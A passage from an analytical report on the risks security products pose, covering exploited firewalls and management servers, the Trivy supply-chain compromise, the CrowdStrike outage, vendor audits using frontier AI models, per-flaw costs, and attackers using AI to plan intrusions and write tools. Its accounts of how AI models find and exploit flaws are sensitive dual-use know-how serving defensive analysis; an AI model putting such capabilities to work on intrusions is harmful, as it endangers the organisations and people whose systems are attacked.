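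This comparison covers only nine days, and a hacked firewall at a government contractor attracts more investigators than a hacked small-business website. *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* (Greig, 2026) reports that GreyNoise, a company that monitors internet attacks, had seen at least six successful uses of PHP2Shell by 29 October, so attackers may also have compromised systems other than firewalls. WordPress may also have been technically harder to attack.

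But there are reasons to expect a real difference between security appliances and websites. Dream found that the attackers had tailored their exploit to particular versions of the firewall software. That effort is worthwhile when many customers run identical appliances, whereas websites vary more in their setup. Website owners could also take a site offline while they patched it, and hundreds did on the day of the release. Shutting down a VPN gateway cuts off remote staff, so owners have more reason to leave it running.

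The product's purpose also affects what attackers gain. Attackers who compromise a web server that is properly separated from the internal network may gain control of only the website, but a VPN gateway can't be separated to the same degree because it has to connect remote users to that network.

Some of the exposure is avoidable, though. Dream describes the Palo Alto Networks campaign as an example of what can happen when a firewall's management page faces the internet. A firewall can filter traffic with that page closed to outsiders, so those owners could have kept the same firewall and configured it more safely. A VPN login page, however, has to stay reachable. Moving it to a cloud service lets the provider patch it for all customers at once, but a flaw in the provider's system could then expose many of them together.

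## Case reports of attacks on endpoint agents, management servers and scanners

Security products deeper inside a network are harder for an outsider to reach than a VPN gateway, but some of them control thousands of machines. Attackers may exploit a flaw in an endpoint agent or its management server, or tamper with a product before customers install it. A faulty update can also do a lot of damage without an attacker.

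### Endpoint agents

Many flaws in endpoint agents give more privileges to an attacker who already has a foothold on the machine, rather than letting in someone from outside, so they are not routes for initial access.

Attackers can get in through an endpoint agent because agents inspect files and traffic from untrusted sources. The best-known case is the Witty worm, which spread in March 2004 through a flaw in security software from the company Internet Security Systems and infected about 12,000 computers.

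The flaws that attackers exploited in 2026 in Microsoft Defender, the protection that comes with Windows, are less useful to an outsider. CISA added one to the KEV catalogue on 22 April, according to NIST's *CVE-2026-33825*, and two more on 20 May. The April flaw and one of the May flaws let attackers raise their privileges on a machine. Malwarebytes' *Microsoft Defender vulnerabilities are being exploited in the wild* (2026) explains that an attacker needs some access to the machine before using that May flaw, and can then gain SYSTEM privileges, which amount to full control of Windows. Help Net Security's *Microsoft Defender vulnerabilities exploited in the wild (CVE-2026-41091, CVE-2026-45498)* reports that the other May flaw can stop Defender from working. No details of how attackers were using the two May flaws were public when The Hacker News (2026) covered them.

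That May, Trend Micro disclosed seven flaws in the agents of its endpoint protection system, Apex One. According to JVN (2026), an entry in a Japanese vulnerability database, all seven let someone who can already access the agent gain higher privileges. Trend Micro did not flag any of them as exploited.

Flaws like these make other intrusions worse, but they don't raise q, the yearly chance that the product is itself the way in. In the middle case of the expected-loss table, the product prevented 6 percentage points of yearly risk and left 9 points in place. If the agent is never the way in, its flaws would have to make the remaining intrusions about 67% more costly before the agent did more harm than good. That seems unlikely, because an attacker with a foothold on a Windows machine can often gain higher privileges in other ways.

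Attackers also try to disable agents, which lowers b, the share of intrusions that the product prevents. This might partly explain why 60% of Akira's victims in At-Bay's data had EDR. A disabled agent wastes the owner's money, but it doesn't leave them more exposed than having no agent.

The Defender and Apex One flaws can't show that attackers rarely get in through agents. If a malicious attachment exploited the agent that scanned it, investigators might record an email attack and never suspect the agent. AI could also make such flaws easier to find, since a model can search an agent's file-reading code just as it can search a gateway's login page. But unlike most appliances, agents usually update themselves, so a fix can reach most machines without any work by their owners.

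### Management servers

The evidence that attackers get in from outside is much clearer for management servers. Cisco's Secure Firewall Management Center lets administrators control many Cisco firewalls from one place. On 4 March 2026, Cisco disclosed a flaw in it that could let an outsider take full control of the server without logging in. The flaw has the maximum severity score of 10, according to GCVE (2026), a vulnerability database that reproduces Cisco's record.

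Attackers had been using the flaw for more than five weeks by then. AWS's *Amazon threat intelligence teams identify Interlock ransomware campaign targeting enterprise firewalls* dates the first activity to 26 January and attributes it to the Interlock ransomware gang. The post also describes the gang as having only "a week's head start", which doesn't match its own dates.

The Record's *Interlock ransomware gang exploited Cisco firewall zero-day weeks before disclosure* reports that Cisco confirmed the exploitation on 18 March, the day Amazon published its findings. CISA added the flaw to the KEV catalogue a day later and gave federal agencies three days to act. Before Cisco's confirmation, owners had had a patch for two weeks but no public warning that a ransomware gang was using the flaw.

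The scale of the campaign is unclear. Amazon first saw the attacks on its decoy servers. Its analysts posed as a compromised victim, which led them to a poorly secured server where the gang kept its tools. The server had separate folders for individual targets, so the gang was clearly after more than one organisation, but Amazon doesn't say how many. Cisco records only "attempted exploitation", while CISA lists the flaw as used in ransomware campaigns.

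Interlock also may not have used the server's control over firewalls. The tools Amazon found were for mapping Windows networks and keeping access to them, apparently to prepare for encrypting a whole organisation's machines. Amazon doesn't describe any changes to the firewalls. The gang could have done much the same from any other server connected to the internal network, so this case is better evidence about q than about k, the relative cost of an intrusion through the product.

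Cisco's record lists the flaw as discovered internally. If Cisco found it through its own search and not by investigating an attack, then Cisco and a criminal gang found the same flaw independently within a fairly short time. Like PHP2Shell, this would suggest that two parties find the same flaw more often than Ablon and Bogart's figure of 5.7% a year.

Apex One has a management server too, and attackers have targeted it at least twice. In August 2025, Trend Micro disclosed a flaw in the server's administration console that attackers could exploit without logging in, and reported at least one attempt to do so. The attacker's code would run under a Windows account meant for web services, according to Zero Day Initiative's *Trend Micro Apex One Console Command Injection Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025). Such accounts normally have limited rights, so an attacker would probably have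 needed another step to control the whole server.

Trend Micro secured its hosted version on 31 July 2025 with no downtime, but customers who ran their own server had to wait until 5 August for a stopgap. It failed on some systems, and Trend Micro revised it the next day. Even when it worked, it disabled one way of installing new agents. The permanent patch came on 15 August.

The second Apex One case, in May 2026, involved a zero-day that attackers could use to extend their access but not to get in. Help Net Security's *Actively exploited Trend Micro Apex One flaw gets CISA warning (CVE-2026-34926)* reports that attackers must already have administrator credentials for the server, and can then use the flaw to send malicious code to the agents the server manages. Trend Micro had seen at least one attempt to use the flaw. Customers of the hosted version had received the server fixes in April.

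FortiClient EMS, another such server, manages Fortinet's agents on Windows, macOS and mobile devices, according to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Vulnerability impacting Fortinet FortiClientEMS*. ThaiCERT's *Fortinet Releases Emergency Patch for FortiClient EMS Vulnerability* reports that security researchers saw attempts to exploit a zero-day in the server from 31 March 2026. Fortinet's *API authentication and authorization bypass*, published on 4 April, confirms the attacks, which needed no login, and directs customers to an emergency fix. CISA added the flaw to the KEV catalogue on 6 April.

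Cal-CSIC's *Critical Improper Access Control Zero Day Vulnerability in FortinetClient EMS*, an advisory from California's state government, warns that the flaw can give an attacker complete control of the server and potentially of the machines it manages. It does not report that any attacker has taken control of those machines. In the same week, attackers were also exploiting an older flaw in the server that Fortinet had fixed months before, according to Help Net Security's *FortiClient EMS zero-day exploited, emergency hotfixes available (CVE-2026-35616)*. Unlike the zero-day, which threatened everyone running the affected versions, the older flaw threatened only those who had fallen behind on patches.

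Moses, a security chief at Amazon, has reported that an advanced group exploited a zero-day in Cisco's Identity Service Engine, a central system that controls which users and devices can join a network.

These cases complicate the advice to manage security devices centrally. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company has 100 firewalls, each with a 1% yearly chance of a break-in. Attackers would take over one firewall a year on average. A management server that halves this risk by preventing configuration mistakes lowers the average to 0.5. But if the server has a 1% yearly chance of a break-in that lets attackers take over all 100 firewalls, it adds 1 to the average, for a total of 1.5. In this example, central management reduces the risk only if the server's yearly chance of a break-in is below 0.5%.

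Taking the server off the public internet is an obvious way to reduce that chance. According to Cisco's record, its flaw is less exposed if outsiders can't reach the management interface. Unlike a VPN login page, a firewall management server only needs to be reachable by a few administrators. Servers that manage laptops are harder to keep off the public internet because the laptops may have to contact them from anywhere. For those, a hosted service may be the better option, though it carries the same shared risk as a cloud VPN.

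### The compromise of the Trivy scanner

Attackers can also reach a product's users by compromising its maker. Trivy is a free vulnerability scanner from Aqua Security, which also sells commercial security products. Many developers run it automatically each time they build their software. The build systems that run it often hold credentials, such as the keys for a company's cloud accounts or for publishing its programs.

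In late February 2026, attackers stole a privileged access token from the Trivy project, according to a timeline by the blogger Robert. Aqua disclosed the theft on 1 March and replaced its credentials, but not all at once. Mondoo's *CVE-2026-33634* explains that the attackers could have used a still-valid credential to steal the new ones over a few days.

On 19 March, the attackers published a malicious version of Trivy that stole credentials. InfoQ's *Open Source Security Tool Trivy Hit by Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reports that the maintainers confirmed the release. According to Wiz, it reached users through GitHub and major package registries. Aqua removed it about three hours later.

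The attackers also tampered with trivy-action, a component that runs Trivy automatically on GitHub, by redirecting 76 of its 77 version labels to malicious code. In Robert's timeline, that code was removed at the same three-hour mark, but batch12's *Trivy Security Tool Supply Chain Compromised by Threat Actor in March 2026* reports that trivy-action was exposed for about 12 hours.

Aqua Security's first attempt to shut the attackers out failed, and the company acknowledged that they had regained access to its systems. On 22 March, two more malicious versions appeared on the Docker Hub registry, and the attackers published some of Aqua's private code. TechNadu reports that the incident didn't affect Aqua's commercial products.

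The number of victims is uncertain. Minimus' *Trivy v0.69.4 Software Supply Chain Attack* cites an estimate of at least 1,000 corporate cloud-software environments, but Minimus is a vendor and doesn't show where the estimate comes from. Many of the organisations that ran the malicious code may also have escaped serious harm. In the SolarWinds attack of 2020, Russian spies put a backdoor into updates for a network-monitoring product. Up to 18,000 customers installed the updates, but the spies broke into only about 100 companies and nine US agencies.

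Trivy users who installed the new version within three hours of its release got the malicious program, while a company that waited a day before updating would have avoided it. Waiting didn't protect users of trivy-action, because the attackers had also changed the labels of old versions. A user who asked for a version from months earlier could have received the malicious code. Only users who specified the exact code, rather than a version label, could be confident of getting what they had chosen.

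The attackers used stolen credentials, and nothing in these accounts suggests that they exploited a flaw in Trivy's scanning code. Finding software flaws more easily doesn't directly make credentials easier to steal. The scanner was plainly the way in for any company that lost its cloud keys this way, and the loss could easily have outweighed any harm the scanner had prevented. Most users didn't run a malicious version, and Trivy remained as useful to them as before.

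### The CrowdStrike outage and the Windows kernel

The faulty CrowdStrike update of July 2024 took down 8.5 million Windows PCs and servers, according to Warren's *Microsoft's new Windows Resiliency Initiative aims to avoid another CrowdStrike incident* (2024). SecurityWeek's *Microsoft to Preview New Windows Endpoint Security Platform After CrowdStrike Outage* (2025) attributes the crash to an improperly tested update. A machine that crashes while starting up may be unable to download the corrected update, which makes recovery slow.

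The expected-loss formula leaves out outages. Suppose, again using invented figures, that an agent has a 2% yearly chance of causing a major outage, and that the outage costs the agent's owner a tenth as much as a serious intrusion. That adds 0.2 percentage points to the yearly risk, far less than the 6 points the agent saved in the middle case. A hospital or an airline might put the cost of an outage much higher. If it were ten times the cost of a serious intrusion, outages would add 20 points, and the agent would add more risk than it removed.

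The outage also indicates roughly how many machines an attacker could reach through a vendor's update system. The 8.5 million affected computers were set up to accept CrowdStrike's updates, so an attacker who controlled that system would not have to break into each one. A malicious update would still have to pass any checks CrowdStrike has added since the outage.

Microsoft responded by working with security vendors to move their products out of the kernel. They met in September 2024, and most of the public statements were supportive. ESET, which makes endpoint protection, said in Microsoft's *Taking steps that drive resiliency and security for Windows customers* (2024) that it supported changes that made Windows measurably more stable, on the condition that they didn't weaken security or affect performance. Its concern is reasonable, because vendors had security reasons for using kernel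 code.

In June 2025, Microsoft's *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* announced a private trial of a system that lets security products run outside the kernel, as ordinary applications do. CRN's *Upcoming Microsoft Security, Resilience Updates* reported that the trial would start that July. According to Channel Dive, about 100 security companies belonged to Microsoft's partner programme, which also introduced new reliability requirements, but only a dozen or so were working closely on the kernel changes. That smaller group held most of the market.

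The interface Microsoft released in November 2026 is available on Windows 11 and covers files, processes and the registry, where Windows keeps its settings. Microsoft's description of the first release doesn't mention network traffic, so some products may still need kernel code to intercept it. Two of the five Sophos drivers Watkiss describes do this. Windows can also recover if a security product's rules cause problems at startup.

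Few customers will have benefited from the interface yet. Of the eight products on Microsoft's list, only those from Sophos and Bitdefender were due to adopt it before the end of 2026. Microsoft Defender is due to follow in early 2027, but only as a preview. A vendor can also adopt the interface and keep its kernel drivers, as CrowdStrike seems to intend. A faulty driver could then still crash the machine.

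Moving security products out of the kernel should make accidental crashes less damaging, but it does much less to stop attackers. One of the exploited Defender flaws gave attackers SYSTEM privileges, which a program can have without running in the kernel and which still amount to full control of Windows. The move also doesn't secure management servers or vendors' update systems.

### Reach, privilege and frequency

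The table compares the routes using the cases described so far, including the 2024 attack on FortiManager, Fortinet's firewall management server. The last column counts flaws and incidents, because the number of victims is mostly unknown.

| Route | Privilege gained | Reach of one success | Known cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaw in an endpoint agent | Up to full control of a machine where the attacker already has a foothold | One machine | Two exploited Defender flaws in spring 2026, plus one that disables Defender |
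| Flaw in a management server | From a limited account to full control of the server | One organisation, or the clients of a service provider | Five flaws usable without a login since September 2024, and one that needs administrator rights |
| Malicious release | Whatever the product can read or change | Perhaps 1,000 organisations for Trivy | Trivy in 2026 |
| Faulty update | None, since there is no attacker | 8.5 million machines for CrowdStrike | CrowdStrike in 2024 |

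The table may overstate how much the rare events matter to a typical owner. The CrowdStrike update reached far more machines than any attack here, but it gave nobody access to the data on them. Agent flaws may cause more total harm than the table suggests, because an attacker can reuse the same flaw on many machines. The reports don't show how often that happened.

Easier discovery of flaws probably matters most for management servers. Attackers have already broken into these servers through flaws that require no login, and one break-in can expose hundreds of devices. Many owners run the servers themselves and have to install each patch, whereas agents mostly update automatically. Agents could become a more serious entry route if AI finds flaws in them that an outsider can exploit with an email or a web page. Automatic updates would help against those flaws only after the vendor knew about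 them.

These cases give little reason to raise the earlier estimate of how many break-ins start with security products. A management server is accessible to fewer outsiders than a VPN gateway is, and the advisories confirm exploitation but do not show large numbers of victims.

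## Tests of how many flaws AI finds in security products

Case reports cover only the flaws that attackers used and somebody noticed. Tests that search the products directly give a better idea of how many more remain. In 2026 two large firewall makers, Palo Alto Networks and Fortinet, searched their own products with the strongest AI models they could get. The security company Forescout tried a similar search on other makers' devices, spending about the price of a laptop on AI.

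### Palo Alto Networks' audit

In April 2026, Palo Alto Networks began testing Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had kept from the public because it was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. The company got access through Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic let selected organisations search important software for flaws before attackers had a comparable model. It also used Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber.

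Palo Alto Networks' *Defender's Guide to the Frontier AI Impact on Cybersecurity* (2026) reported on 13 May that the first full scan, which covered more than 130 products, found 75 issues. The company published them as 26 CVEs, or entries in the public register of vulnerabilities. It normally publishes fewer than five a month. Most of that month's findings came from AI. The company knew of no attacks that used any of the 26.

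The work still took a lot of human effort. In Axios' *Palo Alto Networks says new AI models found 7x more vulnerabilities*, product chief Lee Klarich described building a "harness", software that gives the models context and limits what they do. About 30% of the models' findings were false alarms. The models produced working exploits more than 70% of the time, and in several cases they combined minor flaws into a serious one.

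The security blog flyingpenguin checked the total against the company's advisory feed and found only 23 CVEs for that day, plus a bulletin about browser updates. Three of the 23 were in a product line that came with the company's purchase of CyberArk, although the announcement said it excluded CyberArk's flaws. The remaining 20 are still more than four times the usual number, so the correction doesn't change the main finding.

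The flyingpenguin blog's complaint about severity is harder to settle. Palo Alto Networks labelled none of the 23 flaws critical and only three high, but on the usual ten-point scale, three would be critical (9 or above) and another 17 high (7 to 8.9). The blog also argues that ordinary code-checking tools have found mistakes of these kinds for over twenty years. It may be right, but these mistakes were still in the products in May 2026.

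Most of the 23 flaws are of little use to an attacker looking for a way in. Only eight are in the software that runs the company's firewalls, and several others require an administrator's login or existing access to the machine. The three flaws with critical scores are the clearest candidates for initial access. All three are in the firewall software and need no login, but one affects only a configuration that the company has long advised against. The scan of 130 products may therefore have found only two or three flaws that would add much to q, the yearly chance that the product is itself the way in.

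On 9 April, two days after the company began testing Mythos, someone tried to exploit a different flaw in the company's firewalls, and succeeded about a week later. That flaw let an outsider take full control without logging in. The company disclosed it on 5 May and released a patch on 13 May, the day it announced the audit. flyingpenguin concludes that the AI scan missed a worse flaw than any it found. The scan may not have reached that code before the company learned of the attacks, but either way the audit didn't find the flaw in time to protect the first victims.

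The audit also didn't prevent the October break-ins through PHP2Shell, which used flaws in code the company hadn't written. Palo Alto Networks itself advises companies to scan the open-source software they depend on.

### Fortinet's tests with and without source code

Fortinet first gave the models only firmware, the finished software that runs on a device, to match what an attacker would have. Outsiders can get a product's firmware but don't normally have the source code that programmers write. The models worked out how the firmware operated, looked for flaws, discarded the implausible ones and tried the rest on running systems.

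Fortinet's first tests with AI models did not find large numbers of exploitable flaws, according to a company post of 30 June, published in Japanese by ASCII.jp as *AI時代における倫理的かつ責任ある製品開発と脆弱性開示、フォーティネットの製品セキュリティポリシーを解説* (2026). Fortinet then gave the models source code and ran more than 100 tests across 30 product families, with more substantial results. Of the findings, 40% were real vulnerabilities, 30% were false alarms, and 30% were departures from good practice that nobody could exploit.

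If this difference holds up, it favours vendors, because they can search in a way that most attackers can't. But Fortinet gave no count for the firmware tests and didn't say whether it spent as much effort on them, so the size of the advantage is unknown. Fortinet also has a commercial reason to reassure customers that outsiders would struggle to find flaws in its products.

In the firmware tests, the models were also very good at comparing two versions of the firmware and writing exploits for flaws that Fortinet had already fixed. Keeping source code private therefore does little to protect customers who haven't installed a patch. Fortinet judged the short-term risk from newly discovered flaws to be fairly low, but expected that to change quickly as models improved. The tests are about six months old, which is a long time at the current pace of AI progress.

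*Fortinet、AIで発見した重大な脆弱性を複数製品で修正* (三村, 2026) reports that Fortinet released updates in October for flaws found with AI and held back the details until 10 November, which gave customers a few weeks to update. The delay can't have fully protected them, since an attacker with a good AI model could have found the flaws by comparing the old and new firmware.

*CVE-2026-126259* (Bailey, 2026) reports that Fortinet's November release listed 98 CVEs, 18 of them critical and 76 high, and that Fortinet knew of no attacks using them. Several of the advisories credit Fortinet staff working with an AI model. Arghire (2026), in *Fortinet Patches Nearly 100 Vulnerabilities*, attributes many of the discoveries, but not all, to frontier AI. An outside researcher found at least one. Bailey counts 89 advisories, but gHale (2026), in *Fortinet Product Fixes Include AI Security Testing*, counts 46.

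By comparison, CESNET's *Fortinet opravuje 14 zraniteľností v 8 produktoch* lists 14 flaws in a previous batch, which CERT-FR's *Multiples vulnérabilités dans les produits Fortinet* (2026) dates to 13 October. November's release was seven times as large, but Fortinet had been searching since at least June. If it had published flaws as it found them, it might have added fewer than 20 a month to its usual dozen or so. Palo Alto Networks' total also came from a first search of code that had accumulated over years, so neither total is evidence of a new monthly rate.

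The search may have left some customers worse off. Bailey notes that Fortinet isn't fixing two of the critical flaws in version 7.0 of its firewall software, and tells owners to move to a newer version. Anyone who stays on 7.0 will keep those two flaws, which are now public.

### Forescout's search on a small budget

Palo Alto Networks and Fortinet had special access to restricted models. In May, Palo Alto Networks estimated that organisations had three to five months before AI-driven exploits became normal. Weaker models were also catching up. Infosecurity Magazine's *Commercial AI Models Show Rapid Gains in Vulnerability Research* describes an earlier Forescout test of 50 models, including open-source models and ones from the criminal underground. All of them completed basic vulnerability research tasks, and half could write working exploits unaided. A year before, 55% of models had failed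 the research tasks and 93% had failed to write exploits.

In November, Forescout published a more realistic test that used generally available Claude models. It covered ten TCP/IP stacks, the software that lets devices communicate over a network. These stacks are used in industrial, medical and network equipment, some of it discontinued and with no vendor left to patch it. *AI uncovers flaws in discontinued devices* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Forescout's researchers confirmed 99 vulnerabilities, 66 of them new. Of the new ones, 52% had high or critical severity.

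The search began with ordinary code scanners, using 32 rules that the team had refined using earlier investigations. AI agents judged whether an attacker could reach and exploit each suspicious piece of code. The system then tried to run the software and trigger the problem, with people stepping in where necessary. The system produced 312 separate candidates, about two-thirds of which were not confirmed as vulnerabilities.

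The automated analysis took about 10 hours and the checking about 80. Forescout compares this with roughly nine months of manual analysis in a project it ran in 2020 and 2021. That comparison overstates the AI's advantage, because the 90 hours leave out the time spent building the system, the earlier project covered 14 stacks, and the researchers knew much more about such software by the time they built the new tool. Even so, checking now takes up most of the remaining work, and an attacker can skip much of it, because they can stop at the first exploit that works instead of examining every plausible report as a vendor must.

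Forescout searched both open-source code and compiled software whose source it didn't have. Its success is consistent with Fortinet's disappointing firmware tests, since the 99 flaws are a combined total for both kinds of code, and old networking components may be easier targets than a current firewall. Forescout's results still show that an outsider with a modest budget can find new flaws in devices that companies use.

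The test matters for security products mainly because of old equipment. Like Forescout's discontinued devices, an unsupported firewall runs code that no longer changes, so attackers can keep searching it with better models, and nobody will fix the flaws they find. The theoretical argument that vendors might use up the supply of flaws doesn't apply to such a device. This gives owners a stronger reason to replace it than its record of past attacks would.

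### What it costs to find a flaw

Palo Alto Networks reportedly spent more than $1 million on model use and found more than two dozen critical flaws. Dividing $1 million by 25 gives about $40,000 per critical flaw.

This estimate is very rough. Both numbers are lower bounds, and the published advisories don't show two dozen critical flaws under either the company's labels or the usual scale. The cost per flaw is more than $330,000 if only the three flaws with scores above 9 count, and about $13,000 if all 75 issues do. The $1 million also covers scans that found nothing, and it presumably leaves out the salaries of the people who built the harness and checked the results. The company may not have paid that amount, since flyingpenguin notes that Anthropic gave Glasswing participants $100 million in usage credits.

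The other two tests were much cheaper.

| Test | What counts as a flaw | Model cost per flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Palo Alto Networks | A critical flaw, by the reported count | About $40,000 |
| Fortinet, with source code | A real vulnerability of any severity | About $540 |
| Forescout | A new, confirmed vulnerability | $18 to $35 |

Fortinet published its own average. The Forescout range comes from dividing its total model cost of $1,200 to $2,300 by 66. Counting only the new flaws with high or critical severity would roughly double both ends of the range.

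The table can't be used to rank the companies by efficiency, because Forescout used cheap scanners to choose where the AI should look, whereas Palo Alto Networks wanted complete coverage of its products. Including labour would also raise the Forescout figure. At an assumed $100 an hour, 80 hours of checking would cost $8,000, several times as much as the models.

Attackers could afford even the highest of these estimates. Akira's average ransom demand in At-Bay's data was $1.2 million, enough to pay for 30 flaws at $40,000 each. However, attackers usually lack source code and need a flaw that lets them in, so a useful flaw in a current firewall might cost them far more than the average flaw cost its vendor. Nobody has published a good estimate of that cost, though one would be more relevant to q than any figure in the table.

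### What kinds of flaws AI finds

A count of flaws may mislead if AI mostly finds unimportant ones. Google's threat analysts examined this using data on vulnerabilities from January 2025 to August 2026. *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026) reports that half of the flaws AI had probably found allowed remote code execution, compared with 26% of the others. Google rated 39% of these probable AI finds low risk, compared with 69% of the others.

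Google thinks the difference arises largely because researchers tend to have AI audit infrastructure and the boundaries between levels of privilege. It doesn't show that AI is better than people at spotting dangerous flaws. If Google is right, security products are likely to get more than their share of attention from attackers as well as researchers. Public records also miss many of the flaws that AI finds, because there is no standard way to credit AI and providers of online services often fix flaws without publishing them.

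Few of the published flaws lead to known attacks. Monthly disclosures for all software rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August, but attackers were seen exploiting only about one in 431 of the year's flaws. At that rate, about 0.2 of Fortinet's 98 flaws would be exploited. The number to expect is surely higher, because Fortinet is a favourite target and nearly all of the 98 were serious. Still, a sevenfold rise in published flaws doesn't imply a sevenfold rise in q.

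A defender's discovery sometimes leads directly to attacks. Hacktron, an AI research agent, found a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access products, which companies use to control access to sensitive systems. One group of attackers exploited the flaw within four days of its public disclosure, and five more did within a week.

### Whether security products are worse than other software

Project Glasswing used the same model to search many kinds of software, so it seems useful for comparison. In its first month, Anthropic and about 50 partners found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities, Techzine reports. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox. Cloudflare, which delivers websites and protects them from attack, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical severity.

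Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects. The model estimated that 6,202 of its 23,019 findings were high or critical, or about six per project. Security firms checked 1,752 findings and confirmed 90.6% of them. Palo Alto Networks, by contrast, reported 75 issues in more than 130 products, or about 0.6 per product.

These data don't show whether security products have more or fewer flaws than open-source software, despite the apparent tenfold difference. The 75 issues are those that remained after the company's own review, while most of the 6,202 are the model's estimates. Several products may also share the same code, so that one flaw affects all of them but is counted once. The totals don't account for how much code each product contains or how long the models spent on it.

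Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* (2026) describes a search of Windows' networking and login code that found 16 new vulnerabilities. Four were critical and allowed remote code execution. One of those four was in a service that sets up encrypted VPN connections, and one of Palo Alto Networks' three most severe flaws was in code that does the same job. Two flaws can't establish a pattern, but they suggest that code for setting up these connections is risky whether a security company or an operating-system maker writes it.

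A fair test would search a firewall, a web server and a file-transfer product with the same model and the same budget per million lines of code. It would count only flaws that an outsider could reach. It would still compare only how many flaws the model finds in each product, not how much harm they do.

### From a single flaw to a whole network

The UK AI Security Institute uses simulated networks to test whether AI can turn the flaws it finds into a break-in, which searches of individual products don't show. In spring 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete both simulations the institute had at the time, according to Techzine.

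The institute then built a harder cyber range, a hardened company network with no deliberately planted way in. In December 2026, it reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* that both OpenAI models had compromised the network in every completed run without human help, doing original security research along the way. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded.

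The $168 isn't comparable with Palo Alto Networks' $40,000, because an audit tries to find every serious flaw in a large range of products, while an attacker needs only one route through one network. This puts vendors at a disadvantage even when both sides have the same model, since an attacker can use any route the vendor misses.

The models also had advantages that an ordinary attacker would lack. The institute had switched off their safeguards, and a setup error gave them more starting access than intended. More importantly for judging security products, nobody responded to alerts, isolated machines or reset passwords, so the test doesn't measure b, the share of intrusions that a product prevents. It does show that hardening a network isn't enough against these models if nobody is watching it, which, if anything, supports monitoring.

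### How many flaws remain

The audits leave little doubt that both firewall makers' products had many flaws that the makers' previous methods had missed. They also show that the price of using AI models is no longer much of an obstacle to searching for flaws. They can't show how many of these flaws remain.

The best evidence that a search can leave many flaws behind comes from Firefox. Mozilla searched version 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. Two versions later, with help from Mythos Preview, it found 271 vulnerabilities, more than ten times as many. Mozilla may have searched harder the second time, and some of the flaws could have been new, but the older model had probably missed most of them. The second total is more striking because Shi and colleagues had found that Firefox was becoming less vulnerable over time.

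A vendor's scan with this year's model may therefore be little help in predicting what next year's will find. Microsoft tried to measure what its system misses by planting 21 flaws, and the system found all of them with no false alarms. That is encouraging, but planted flaws only test for the kinds of mistake the testers thought to plant.

Anthropic's *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026) describes how an internal research model found an 18-year-old flaw in EDK II, the open-source project behind most server firmware. The fix may take months to reach machines. Google's AI found the same flaw independently, according to The Hacker News' *Google and Anthropic AI Found an 18-Year-Old UEFI Flaw* (2026). Along with the PHP flaw that several teams reported, this suggests that strong models often find the same flaws. But these cases can't show how often this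 happens, because flaws that only one model found don't make the news.

By contrast, Klarich's account of the Palo Alto Networks audit suggests that many flaws may remain. He told Axios that Anthropic's and OpenAI's models were similarly powerful but tended to find different kinds of flaws. If their findings overlapped little, the fish-counting method would give a high estimate of the flaws still to be found.

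That estimate would be too high if the models specialise in different kinds of flaw, because two models could then together find nearly every flaw with little overlap. The company could reduce this problem by using its records to work out the overlap separately for each kind of flaw.

Palo Alto Networks was already rescanning its products in May, but it was also giving the models better context and threat intelligence, so the second total wouldn't be directly comparable with the first. For later counts to show whether flaws are running out, vendors would need to publish the model, the computing budget and the amount of new code with each count. The cost of finding each additional flaw would be especially useful, because if it rose from $540 to $50,000 with the same model and the same code, that model would have found nearly all the flaws it could.

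## AI-assisted attacks in the field and the speed of patching

Easier discovery of flaws harms owners only if attackers exploit the flaws before they are fixed. In 2026 Amazon, Google and Palo Alto Networks described attackers who used AI. Other data show how soon attackers exploit a new flaw and how long owners take to fix it, though most of these data are from 2025.

### The FortiGate campaign

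A Russian-speaking individual or small group got into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in over 55 countries from 11 January to 18 February 2026, according to AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026). Amazon saw no use of a software flaw. The attacker logged in through management pages that were exposed to the internet and needed only a weak password.

The attacker copied the firewalls' configurations, which contained more passwords and a map of the network behind each device. The attacker used these to take over the central account directories of several organisations and target their backup servers. Amazon interprets this as preparation for ransomware. There were fewer than 600 victims, because some groups of firewalls appeared to belong to a single large organisation or service provider.

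The attackers used at least two commercial AI services to plan the attacks and write most of the tools. AWS thinks a campaign of this scale would once have required a much larger and more skilled team. That may be true of the campaign as a whole, but I doubt AI made much difference to the first step, trying common passwords on exposed login pages, because criminals had automated that long before language models existed. AI probably helped more with sorting hundreds of stolen configurations and deciding what to do inside unfamiliar networks.

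The attacker did badly against harder targets. According to their own notes, they failed repeatedly because the target had installed a patch or closed a port, and they usually moved on to someone else. They also couldn't fix exploits that didn't work.

The campaign reached about twelve times as many devices as the known PHP2Shell attacks on firewalls and gateways, without exploiting any flaw. This complicates the claim that AI directly increases only the break-ins that begin with a flaw. In the invented example from the opening section, doubling the break-ins through flaws raised the total from 100 to 140. If AI also raised the 60 break-ins through passwords by half, the total would be 170. But an owner can prevent password break-ins without waiting for a patch, by closing the management page to outsiders and requiring a second login step.

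### New flaws found with AI

In May 2026, Google reported the first zero-day exploit that it believed attackers had developed with AI. The target was a popular open-source, web-based system administration tool, not a security product. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) says the exploit bypassed the tool's two-factor authentication but required a valid password. Criminal groups had planned to use it on a large scale, but Google alerted the tool's maker and may have stopped the attack before it began.

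Google inferred AI's role from the exploit's code, which had a tidy, textbook style and included a severity score that the model had apparently made up. Google has "high confidence" in this conclusion and doesn't think the attackers used its own model, Gemini.

For security products, the kind of mistake matters more than the tool. A developer had written an exception into the login check that contradicted the check's purpose. Ordinary code scanners tend to miss such errors because they look for crashes and unsafe handling of data, whereas language models can often work out what the developer intended. VPN gateways also rely on login checks. A November 2026 list of urgent patches includes a fix for a bypass of SonicWall's multi-factor login. Attackers reportedly used the bypass as a zero-day, though there is no known sign that they found it with AI.

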